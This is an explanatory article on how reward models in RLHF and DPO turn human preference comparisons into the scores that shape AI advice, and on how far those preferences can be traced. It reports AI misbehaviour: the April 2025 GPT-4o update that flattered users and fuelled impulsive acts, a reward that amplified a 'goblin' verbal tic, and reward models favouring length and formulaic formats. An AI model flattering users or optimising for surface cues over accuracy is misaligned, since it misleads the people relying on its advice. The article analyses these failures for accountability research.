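# Tracing what reward models learn from human preferences in AI advisers

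## How an adviser learns from human preferences, and what tracing it means

An AI adviser is an AI system whose answers a person uses in making a decision that remains theirs, such as whether to pay down a mortgage, see a doctor about a rash, or sign a lease. Such systems now mostly run on large language models, which first learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, a model has a lot of information about mortgages but doesn't reliably answer questions about them. Given one question, it may continue with another question. Developers therefore train the model further, partly using human judgement. People compare two candidate answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers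 that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

When someone asks an AI adviser about a mortgage, strangers' choices partly shape the answer, but those choices reach the adviser only as a score. An answer can score highly because it shows sound financial caution or merely because it is long, and the score doesn't show which, or whose judgement it reflects. Tracing the preferences behind a piece of advice means working back from the score to the choices, instructions and people that produced it.

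### One comparison, from annotator to adviser

Suppose a person has £20,000 in savings and a mortgage at 4.5%, and asks whether to use the savings to pay down the mortgage. Answer A mentions early-repayment charges and suggests keeping several months' expenses in reserve before overpaying. Answer B recommends paying in the whole sum at once, which would save about £900 of interest in the first year. An annotator (a person or model that labels such pairs) picks A.

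In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) write the basic record of that choice as four items: the prompt, the two responses, and a label of 0 or 1 showing which response was preferred. The record doesn't include the annotator's reason. The label is the same whether the annotator valued the cash reserve, liked the gentler tone, or had once paid an early-repayment charge.

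To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p and puts the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero between the scores means an even chance. A gap of 1.1 means about 75%, or odds of three to one, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 1.3 therefore has no meaning on its own.

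Training adjusts the reward model so as to shrink a loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the annotator:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the annotator prefers the cautious answer A to the confident answer B, but the reward model starts by scoring A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training pushes A's score up and B's down. If A ends at 1.3 and B at 0.2, the gap is 1.1, the probability is 75% and the loss is 0.29. The push on the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so it weakens from 0.62 to 0.25. Labels the model gave a low probability therefore change it more than labels it predicted. Each update also changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a choice about a mortgage can shift the scores of answers about student loans.

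The score itself normally comes from a very simple last step. A language model processes text through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In an ordinary language model the last list serves to predict the next word. For a reward model, developers attach a small linear layer (a "head") that reduces the list to a single weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the final hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Min and colleagues built their reward model this way from Llama-3-8B, a language model with openly available weights. It uses the hidden state at the last token, the last fragment of text in the answer. The underlying network can represent thousands of things about an answer, but they all affect the score through one direction in the space of hidden states, so two answers can get the same score for unrelated reasons.

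Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the reward model takes the annotator's place. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became the standard recipe, for OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. They first wrote model answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, by imitation. Then they ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs each time, across some 33,000 prompts. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The policy, which is the language model under training and later the adviser, wrote an answer. The reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers likelier. A penalty held the policy near its starting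 point:

total reward = r(prompt, answer) − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough against an approximation drifts towards answers that score well without being good.

So the policy receives a score for an answer it has just written, to a question that perhaps no annotator ever saw, rather than the annotator's choice about the mortgage. The scores also depend on who the annotators were. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons a different annotator would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group,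 mostly their labellers and researchers, and don't claim to have captured human values in general.

### How much of current training this covers

Early in 2023, RLHF accounted for most of the interest in post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. But in the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component among several. Instruction tuning teaches the model by imitation to answer in the right form. Preference fine-tuning, where RLHF still dominates, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

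Preference fine-tuning doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which spread through openly documented recipes from late 2023, adjusts the policy directly on the comparison pairs. The comparisons still shape the advice, but there is no separate scorer to inspect. The annotator may also be a language model. Lambert describes a shift from human to synthetic data, including this kind of AI feedback. He also counts rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer, as AI feedback tailored to each prompt. Tracing advice trained with a rubric leads back to whoever wrote the criteria and the model that applied them, instead of to a contractor's choice between two answers.

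The newest training recipes add a step between human preferences and the finished adviser. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. An adviser built this way may have preferences that came from a reward model used to train only one of the specialists. Recipes vary too much between developers for a single figure to describe the share of training that relies on human comparisons.

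For advice, though, the share of training compute is a poor guide to what matters. A program can check that £20,000 at 4.5% comes to £900 a year, but not whether a particular person should keep the money in reserve. Advice consists largely of judgements like the second, for which developers still need a learned score, a comparison or a judging model. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, but rejects the view that this makes it superficial. Style in this sense includes whether the adviser warns, hedges or recommends, which is most of what the person asked for.

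### Traceability is more than an explanation

"Traceability" comes to AI from engineering and from the literature on accountability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) starts from the international standard for software life-cycle processes, which defines traceability as the degree to which relationships can be established between entities, especially where one precedes and gives rise to another. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a more demanding definition in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does.

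Explaining a single answer is a much narrower task than tracing what the adviser learned from human preferences. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) calls this narrower task local explainability, and treats traceability as a separate input to accountability that generally depends on logs. An adviser might explain its mortgage answer by pointing to the user's irregular income. Even if that explanation were accurate, it would not show why the system gives irregular income so much weight or who decided that it should.

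*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) retells a medical case in which explaining a prediction falls far short of tracing where it came from. Researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and the models rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Doctors knew the opposite was true. An explanation of one prediction would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the score, but not why. The models had learned this because a hospital rule sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where closer treatment improved their survival. Nobody could have found that rule by examining the model, and it was discovered because people knew how the data had been produced.

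Large models often cannot be fully explained, so some writers on law and policy treat traceability as the fallback. The European Commission's expert group on AI divided transparency into traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limits. *FUTURE-AI* (2021) applies this division to medical imaging and calls for documentation of the datasets, processes, clinical reference standards and contributors. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) concludes that traceability can serve as a minimum requirement where full explainability is impossible. However, tracing advice all the way back to an annotator would establish where a preference came from, but not whether it was a good one. Kroll makes the more general point that knowing a mechanism does not settle whether it is the right one.

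### The links, and two ways of making them

A full trace for an adviser trained with a reward model would need four links. Someone can record each link during the work or try to reconstruct it later from the finished models and data.

| Link | What a record made at the time would hold | What someone could estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to policy | Model version, hidden instructions and documents behind the answer | How the answer differs from that of the same model before preference training |
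| Policy to reward | Training prompts, scores and saved versions from each run | Which features of an answer raise its score, and whether the policy now produces more of them |
| Reward to comparisons | The exact set of comparisons used in training | How far each comparison moved the scores |
| Comparisons to annotators and instructions | Who labelled, under which guidelines, with any stated reason | Criteria inferred from patterns across many labels |

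In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues made an early attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to the annotators' guidelines. They noticed that the model sometimes hedged on simple questions, offering several possible answers where one was fairly clear. They suspected that their guidelines had partly caused this. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, so the annotators may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This explanation is plausible and covers every step, but they present it only as a suspicion. Testing it would take something like a second set of labels, collected under different guidelines, and a second round of training.

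In 2023, outsiders could hardly have begun to trace what reward models learn. Developers and outside testers examined finished language models closely, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. That year, the newsletter Interconnects called for leading companies to let researchers query their reward models. Records were also weak, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) still finds a gap between official calls for traceability and the logs needed to provide it.

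Recorded and estimated traces fail in different ways. A record can be incomplete, or someone can alter it. Kroll asks that records describe what happened and stay intact until review, and that the reviewer and anyone who relies on the review can see that both are true. Even a perfect record doesn't show how much the training data affected the adviser. It can establish that the mortgage comparison was in the training set, but not whether that comparison made any difference.

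One way to estimate the size of a training example's effect is with an influence function, which approximates how a model would change if that example counted for slightly more or less. Min and colleagues apply influence functions to a reward model to find which comparisons made its predictions worse on a validation set, a separate batch of comparisons chosen for the purpose. The results depend heavily on that batch. If its preferred answers are concise, for example, the method flags labels that favoured length. The mathematics also assumes a loss function with a single well-behaved minimum, which large neural networks do not have. Human reviewers checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and judged 47 of them mislabelled. The method is therefore useful for finding possible errors, but a person still needs to check each one.

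The estimates also depend on what the developer records and keeps. Nobody can compute the influence of a comparison that the developer has thrown away. If no one asked the annotator why they judged the cautious answer better, analysts can only guess at the reason from other choices.

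## What comparison data can and cannot determine about a reward

Guessing an annotator's reasons from other choices works only up to a point, because many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result in use. Some of the ambiguity in an adviser's reward is harmless, but some could change the advice.

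### Scores on different prompts

Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take any reward r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, and add an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same number to every score on one prompt leaves the gaps between its answers unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. Suppose the cautious mortgage answer scores 1.3 and an answer about a rash scores 0.9. Adding 5 to every score on the rash prompt raises the rash answer to 5.9, and the model fits the comparisons exactly as well. An auditor can't take either pair of scores as evidence that the adviser handles one subject better than the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally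 that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators only compare medical answers with medical answers and legal answers with legal ones, their labels provide no common scale.

The offset matters little for training the adviser, because a policy only chooses between answers to the prompt it has received. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt have the same best policy. The offset does matter when someone combines several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or lowest score across a group of models is meaningless if each model has its own offset. Their fix is a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. This makes the models' scores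 comparable by convention, but adds no information about whether annotators thought better of the mortgage answers or the rash answers.

In practice, though, the offsets of trained models are not arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts. Human annotators had rated every answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate batch of answers to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

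Three of those models had learned from pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33. Their raw scores held useful information about which prompts had good answers, even though the training loss didn't require it. This is probably because a network uses the same weights on every prompt, so what it learns about good answers on one prompt carries over to others. The comparisons don't guarantee this, so an auditor who wants to compare scores across prompts has to check them against outside ratings first.

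### Features that occur together

Now suppose a reward depends on just two features of an answer, its length and how well it cites sources:

r = w₁ · length + w₂ · sourcing

Suppose also that in every training pair, one answer is one unit longer and one unit better sourced than the other. The gap between their scores is then w₁ + w₂, and the loss depends only on this sum. If annotators choose the longer, better-sourced answer 75% of the time, the best fit is w₁ + w₂ ≈ 1.1, and any split of that total between the two weights fits equally well.

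| Weight on length | Weight on sourcing | Predicted choice of the longer, better-sourced answer | Predicted choice of a long, unsourced answer over a short, sourced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.1 | 75% | 25% |

The three models are indistinguishable on the training data. Their scores differ when the adviser writes something long with no sources, which it has many chances to do during reinforcement learning.

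Training still produces one particular split. With a penalty on large weights, which is common, each feature would get 0.55 because that makes the sum of squares smallest. An auditor who found those weights might conclude that annotators valued length and sourcing equally, even though the even split came from the penalty. Real features rarely coincide perfectly, but when they nearly do, the split depends on the few pairs in which they differ, and a handful of odd labels among those pairs can change it substantially.

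*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how, if many of the better answers in a dataset are polite or detailed, training may raise the weight on politeness and detail even on prompts where they are irrelevant. Testing the model on held-out comparisons from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the better answers there also tend to be polite or detailed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimises it.

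One remedy is to change how much each comparison counts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on a benchmark. It then uses these estimates to choose weights that should reduce the model's reliance on surface cues, and retrains the model. Reweighting can help only if some pairs separate the features. If none do, every pair constrains only the sum w₁ + w₂, whatever its weight. Someone also has to decide in advance which cues are unwanted, because the surface cues do predict the chosen answer in the original data, and a model that uses them fits the labels correctly.

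A similar ambiguity arises within a single annotator. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a choice as a mixture of value, attention and default:

log-odds of choosing A over B = a · (v(A) − v(B)) + d

Here v is the reward an answer would earn on careful reflection, a is how far that reward influences the choice, and d is a default pull towards one answer. Choosing A 75% of the time corresponds to log-odds of 1.1. An attentive annotator with no default (a = 1, d = 0) would choose A this often if they valued it 1.1 more than B. So would an inattentive annotator who would value B more by 1 on reflection, with a = 0.2 and d = 1.3, since 0.2 × (−1) + 1.3 = 1.1. The paper proves that for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so more labels of the same kind or a larger network can't separate v, a and d. Separating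 them requires different evidence, such as an experiment that varies how long annotators have to read.

### Pooled annotators

Most reward models learn from many people at once. Suppose annotators compare a confident and a cautious answer to a question about a rash. Lay people make up 70% of them and prefer the confident answer 80% of the time. The remaining 30% are clinicians, who prefer it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is:

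0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

The fitted gap is ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36 in favour of the confident answer. A population in which every annotator preferred the confident answer 59% of the time would produce the same gap. Fitting the two groups separately would give a gap of 1.39 for the lay annotators and −2.20 for the clinicians. The pooled model predicts the pooled labels as well as any model could, but it doesn't match the preferences of either group.

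The usual check on annotators, which measures how often they agree, doesn't reveal the split either. Two annotators picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²) in both the divided population and the uniform one. The difference appears only after someone sorts the labels by group, which requires a record of who gave each label. In the divided population, two lay people agree 68% of the time, two clinicians 82%, and a lay person and a clinician 26%. The ranking also depends on who is recruited. If clinicians made up more than about 43% of the pool, the cautious answer would score higher, even though no one's preferences had changed.

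*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines these hidden influences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, but the result identifies the method's target.

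Under a Borda count, how often people prefer an answer matters more than how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each low-income student and −1 unit to everyone else, because it annoys them. If 20% of users have low incomes, including the information brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

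The same thing happens with the rash if the clinicians become more strongly opposed and choose the confident answer only 2% of the time. The pooled gap falls only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.27. But if the separate gaps measure how strongly each group feels, the average preference shifts from 0.31 in favour of the confident answer to 0.20 against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks answers by their average value when hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer. They also prove that no method can recover this ranking in every case from comparisons alone. The clinicians object to confident answers in particular, so their objections aren't this kind of noise.

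Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's public preference data, in which annotators judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward model received no labels showing which was which. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness half, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness half. When it was trained on both, the figure fell to 53%, and this drop revealed that the data mixed two kinds of judgment.

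The spread is also useful in training. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead scored each answer by the low end of its spread, which cut this to 13.4% in the better of their two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this change, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, so the gain came from avoiding disputed answers. For tracing, the method shows that an answer is disputed and roughly how much. It might flag the confident answer about the rash, but it wouldn't show that clinicians were the ones who objected, or why.

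### Reward without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it still involves a reward, which can be derived in a few steps. If π_ref is the starting model, or reference model, and β is the strength of the usual RLHF penalty, the best policy π for a reward r is exactly:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

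r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison, just as c(x) did. What remains is the implicit reward, which measures how much likelier training has made an answer. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β · log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

Rafailov and colleagues train the policy by maximising this probability for the answers annotators chose. Suppose β is 0.5, and training makes the cautious mortgage answer three times as likely as before and the confident one a third as likely. The implicit reward gap is then 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1, which again means a 75% chance that an annotator prefers the cautious answer.

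The adviser and the scorer are the same model, so an auditor doesn't have to work out how faithfully one learned from the other. The reward is also an exact sum over tokens, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. An auditor could therefore see whether the mortgage answer's reward came mainly from the sentence about early-repayment charges or from its polite opening. However, annotators judged whole answers, so the model's division of the reward between sentences may not match what they cared about.

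Computing the implicit reward requires the reference model, which the developer may not have kept or shared. If the developer trained the adviser further after this stage, comparing the final adviser with the reference model mixes the effects of both stages. The auditor also has no separate scorer to check the policy against.

The implicit reward is also less reliable on unfamiliar text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on the same comparisons and found them about equally accurate on familiar data. When the prompts or answers came from other sources, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to a heavier reliance on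 particular words. Raising an answer's implicit reward can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. However, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better when the researchers moved from general questions to mathematics and code. Both kinds started from the same language model and used the same data and loss, so the differences come from the form of the reward, not from the annotators.

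An answer can have a high implicit reward even if the adviser is unlikely to give it. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test cases, but the model couldn't produce any valid routes. Training had made valid routes more likely than they were under the starting model, but still very unlikely.

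### Whether a score has to explain anything

Lambert and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to the history of the method. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control theory, where an engineer can define success exactly, for example as using the least energy. RLHF instead measures success with a learned preference score, without an equally clear idea of what the best possible score would mean. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, the usual justification for expressing preferences as one number, applies to one individual with consistent preferences. RLHF data come from many annotators, whose preferences change over time and can depend on how the options appear on screen.

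The paper lists assumptions that developers make, including that all preferences can be measured, that pairwise choices are a suitable way to represent human values, that one model can represent many people by pooling their labels, and that a higher score means better behaviour. Developers also assume that a reward model's preferences come only from the comparisons, although some come from the base model. The paper also raises the question of whether a comparison about healthcare should count the same as one about food.

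These objections are mostly questions rather than findings. Doubts about whether preferences can be measured at all are a limited problem, because a developer can treat the score only as a prediction of choices. The objection to pooling is much harder to avoid, as the rash example shows.

The last step of training needs a single number for each answer, because an algorithm has to rank answers to make some likelier than others. A developer could add that a score can rank answers accurately without explaining why. But the scores don't have to be reduced to one number before that step. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept a distribution of scores for each answer and reduced it to one number only when choosing between answers.

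The theory partly supports the reply on accuracy. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the ambiguity they study is harmless if the aim is to find the best policy in the environment where the reward was learned. But the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment behaves differently. That proof concerns sequences of decisions with rewards that depend on what happens next, so it doesn't apply directly to scoring a single answer. But reinforcement learning causes a related change by moving the adviser towards answers unlike those the annotators compared.

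Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models trained on the same preferences can differ. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. For judging helpful dialogue, the middle-sized models averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on, and using larger reward models didn't eliminate it. So a developer who checks only accuracy can't know which of 25 different advisers the training will produce.

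Choosing a reward model by its accuracy within prompts can also mean choosing the wrong one for another task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without information about the average rating of each prompt's answers. At the larger of two sizes, the model without this information ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, at 76.1% against 75.3%, but the answers it picked as the best across all prompts were worse by 0.12 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

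Averaging several reward models cancels out some of their errors, especially if the models come from different pretraining runs, but it doesn't remove errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that assistants tuned for helpfulness against groups of reward models averaged this way still overused formulaic answer formats, because every model in the group scored those formats highly.

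## Incidents and user studies: what untraced preferences do to advice

Formulaic formatting is only an annoyance, but an incident in April 2025 was more serious. Changes to the rewards used to train ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, seem to have produced a model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial habit, overuse of the word "goblin", to one reward. The company could search its own models, data and logs in both cases, but it did not publish a trace back to the individual judgements behind either reward.

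### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

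The problem was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin", but compared the longer one that followed on 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on many weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

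A change in weights can do this even if every signal keeps working as before. Suppose the main signal scores a cautious mortgage answer 0.6 higher than one that praises the user's plan, and the thumbs signal scores the praising answer 0.4 higher. Training favours the praising answer once the thumbs signal carries more than 60% of the total weight. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. A thumbs-up also records less than a preference comparison, because it rates one answer without comparing it to another.

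OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. The company launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, much as the new reward did, so a model that pleased users too much would tend to do well on both.

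The cause is still partly a guess, because the update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI does not report training a version without the thumbs signal, which would have tested how much that signal contributed. It also does not describe what the primary signal measured or whose judgements it was based on.

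OpenAI's promised changes mostly concern testing and release. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality, reliability and deception problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics are good. It also planned to add an opt-in trial phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and disclose known limitations with each update. In its first post, it had said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback. It did not promise to publish the sources of the data behind its rewards.

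### The goblin investigation

The second investigation got further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) recounts that users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

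The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and staff now looked at where they appeared. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so staff suspected that training was amplifying it.

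OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored the answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the answer. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The audit therefore shows that mentions of creatures were associated with high scores, but not whether the reward model responded to the word or to the surrounding style. Swapping the word for a neutral one and rescoring the answer would have helped separate the two, but OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

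The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. Staff found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from one setting to the other. It also explains that once training rewards a tic, the model produces it more often, and if developers reuse the model's answers as examples for later training by imitation, the model can become even more likely to produce it. A search of GPT-5.5's imitation data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

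OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and staff had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

The investigation connected a habit in the finished model to a reward and to later training data, and the evidence fits that account well. But OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the reward, and some other change during training could have raised both sets of mentions. It also does not state what kind of model produced the reward, which could have been a reward model trained on preference comparisons or a language model grading answers against a rubric. So nobody outside the company can tell whether the preference for goblins began with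 annotators, the wording of some criteria, or the grading model. OpenAI has not released the data needed to check its account.

The investigators had a great advantage because they could search for the word "goblin". No such word marks financial advice that is slightly too agreeable, so someone has to define "too agreeable" and build a way to measure it before they can plot the trend.

### What people do with the advice

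OpenAI did not measure in either investigation whether anyone made a worse decision. The best evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 widely used models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

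They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

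| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to these two outcomes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

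Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. If they had been annotators, their labels would have favoured the replies that made them less willing to apologise, and a reward model that learned this preference would have predicted their choices correctly. Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models in this direction. Their experiments can't show this because they varied how sycophantic the replies were, not how the model was trained. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so some of the gap may be due to disapproving replies that made people doubt themselves.

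Medical advice can fail even when it contains no flattery. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked through scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

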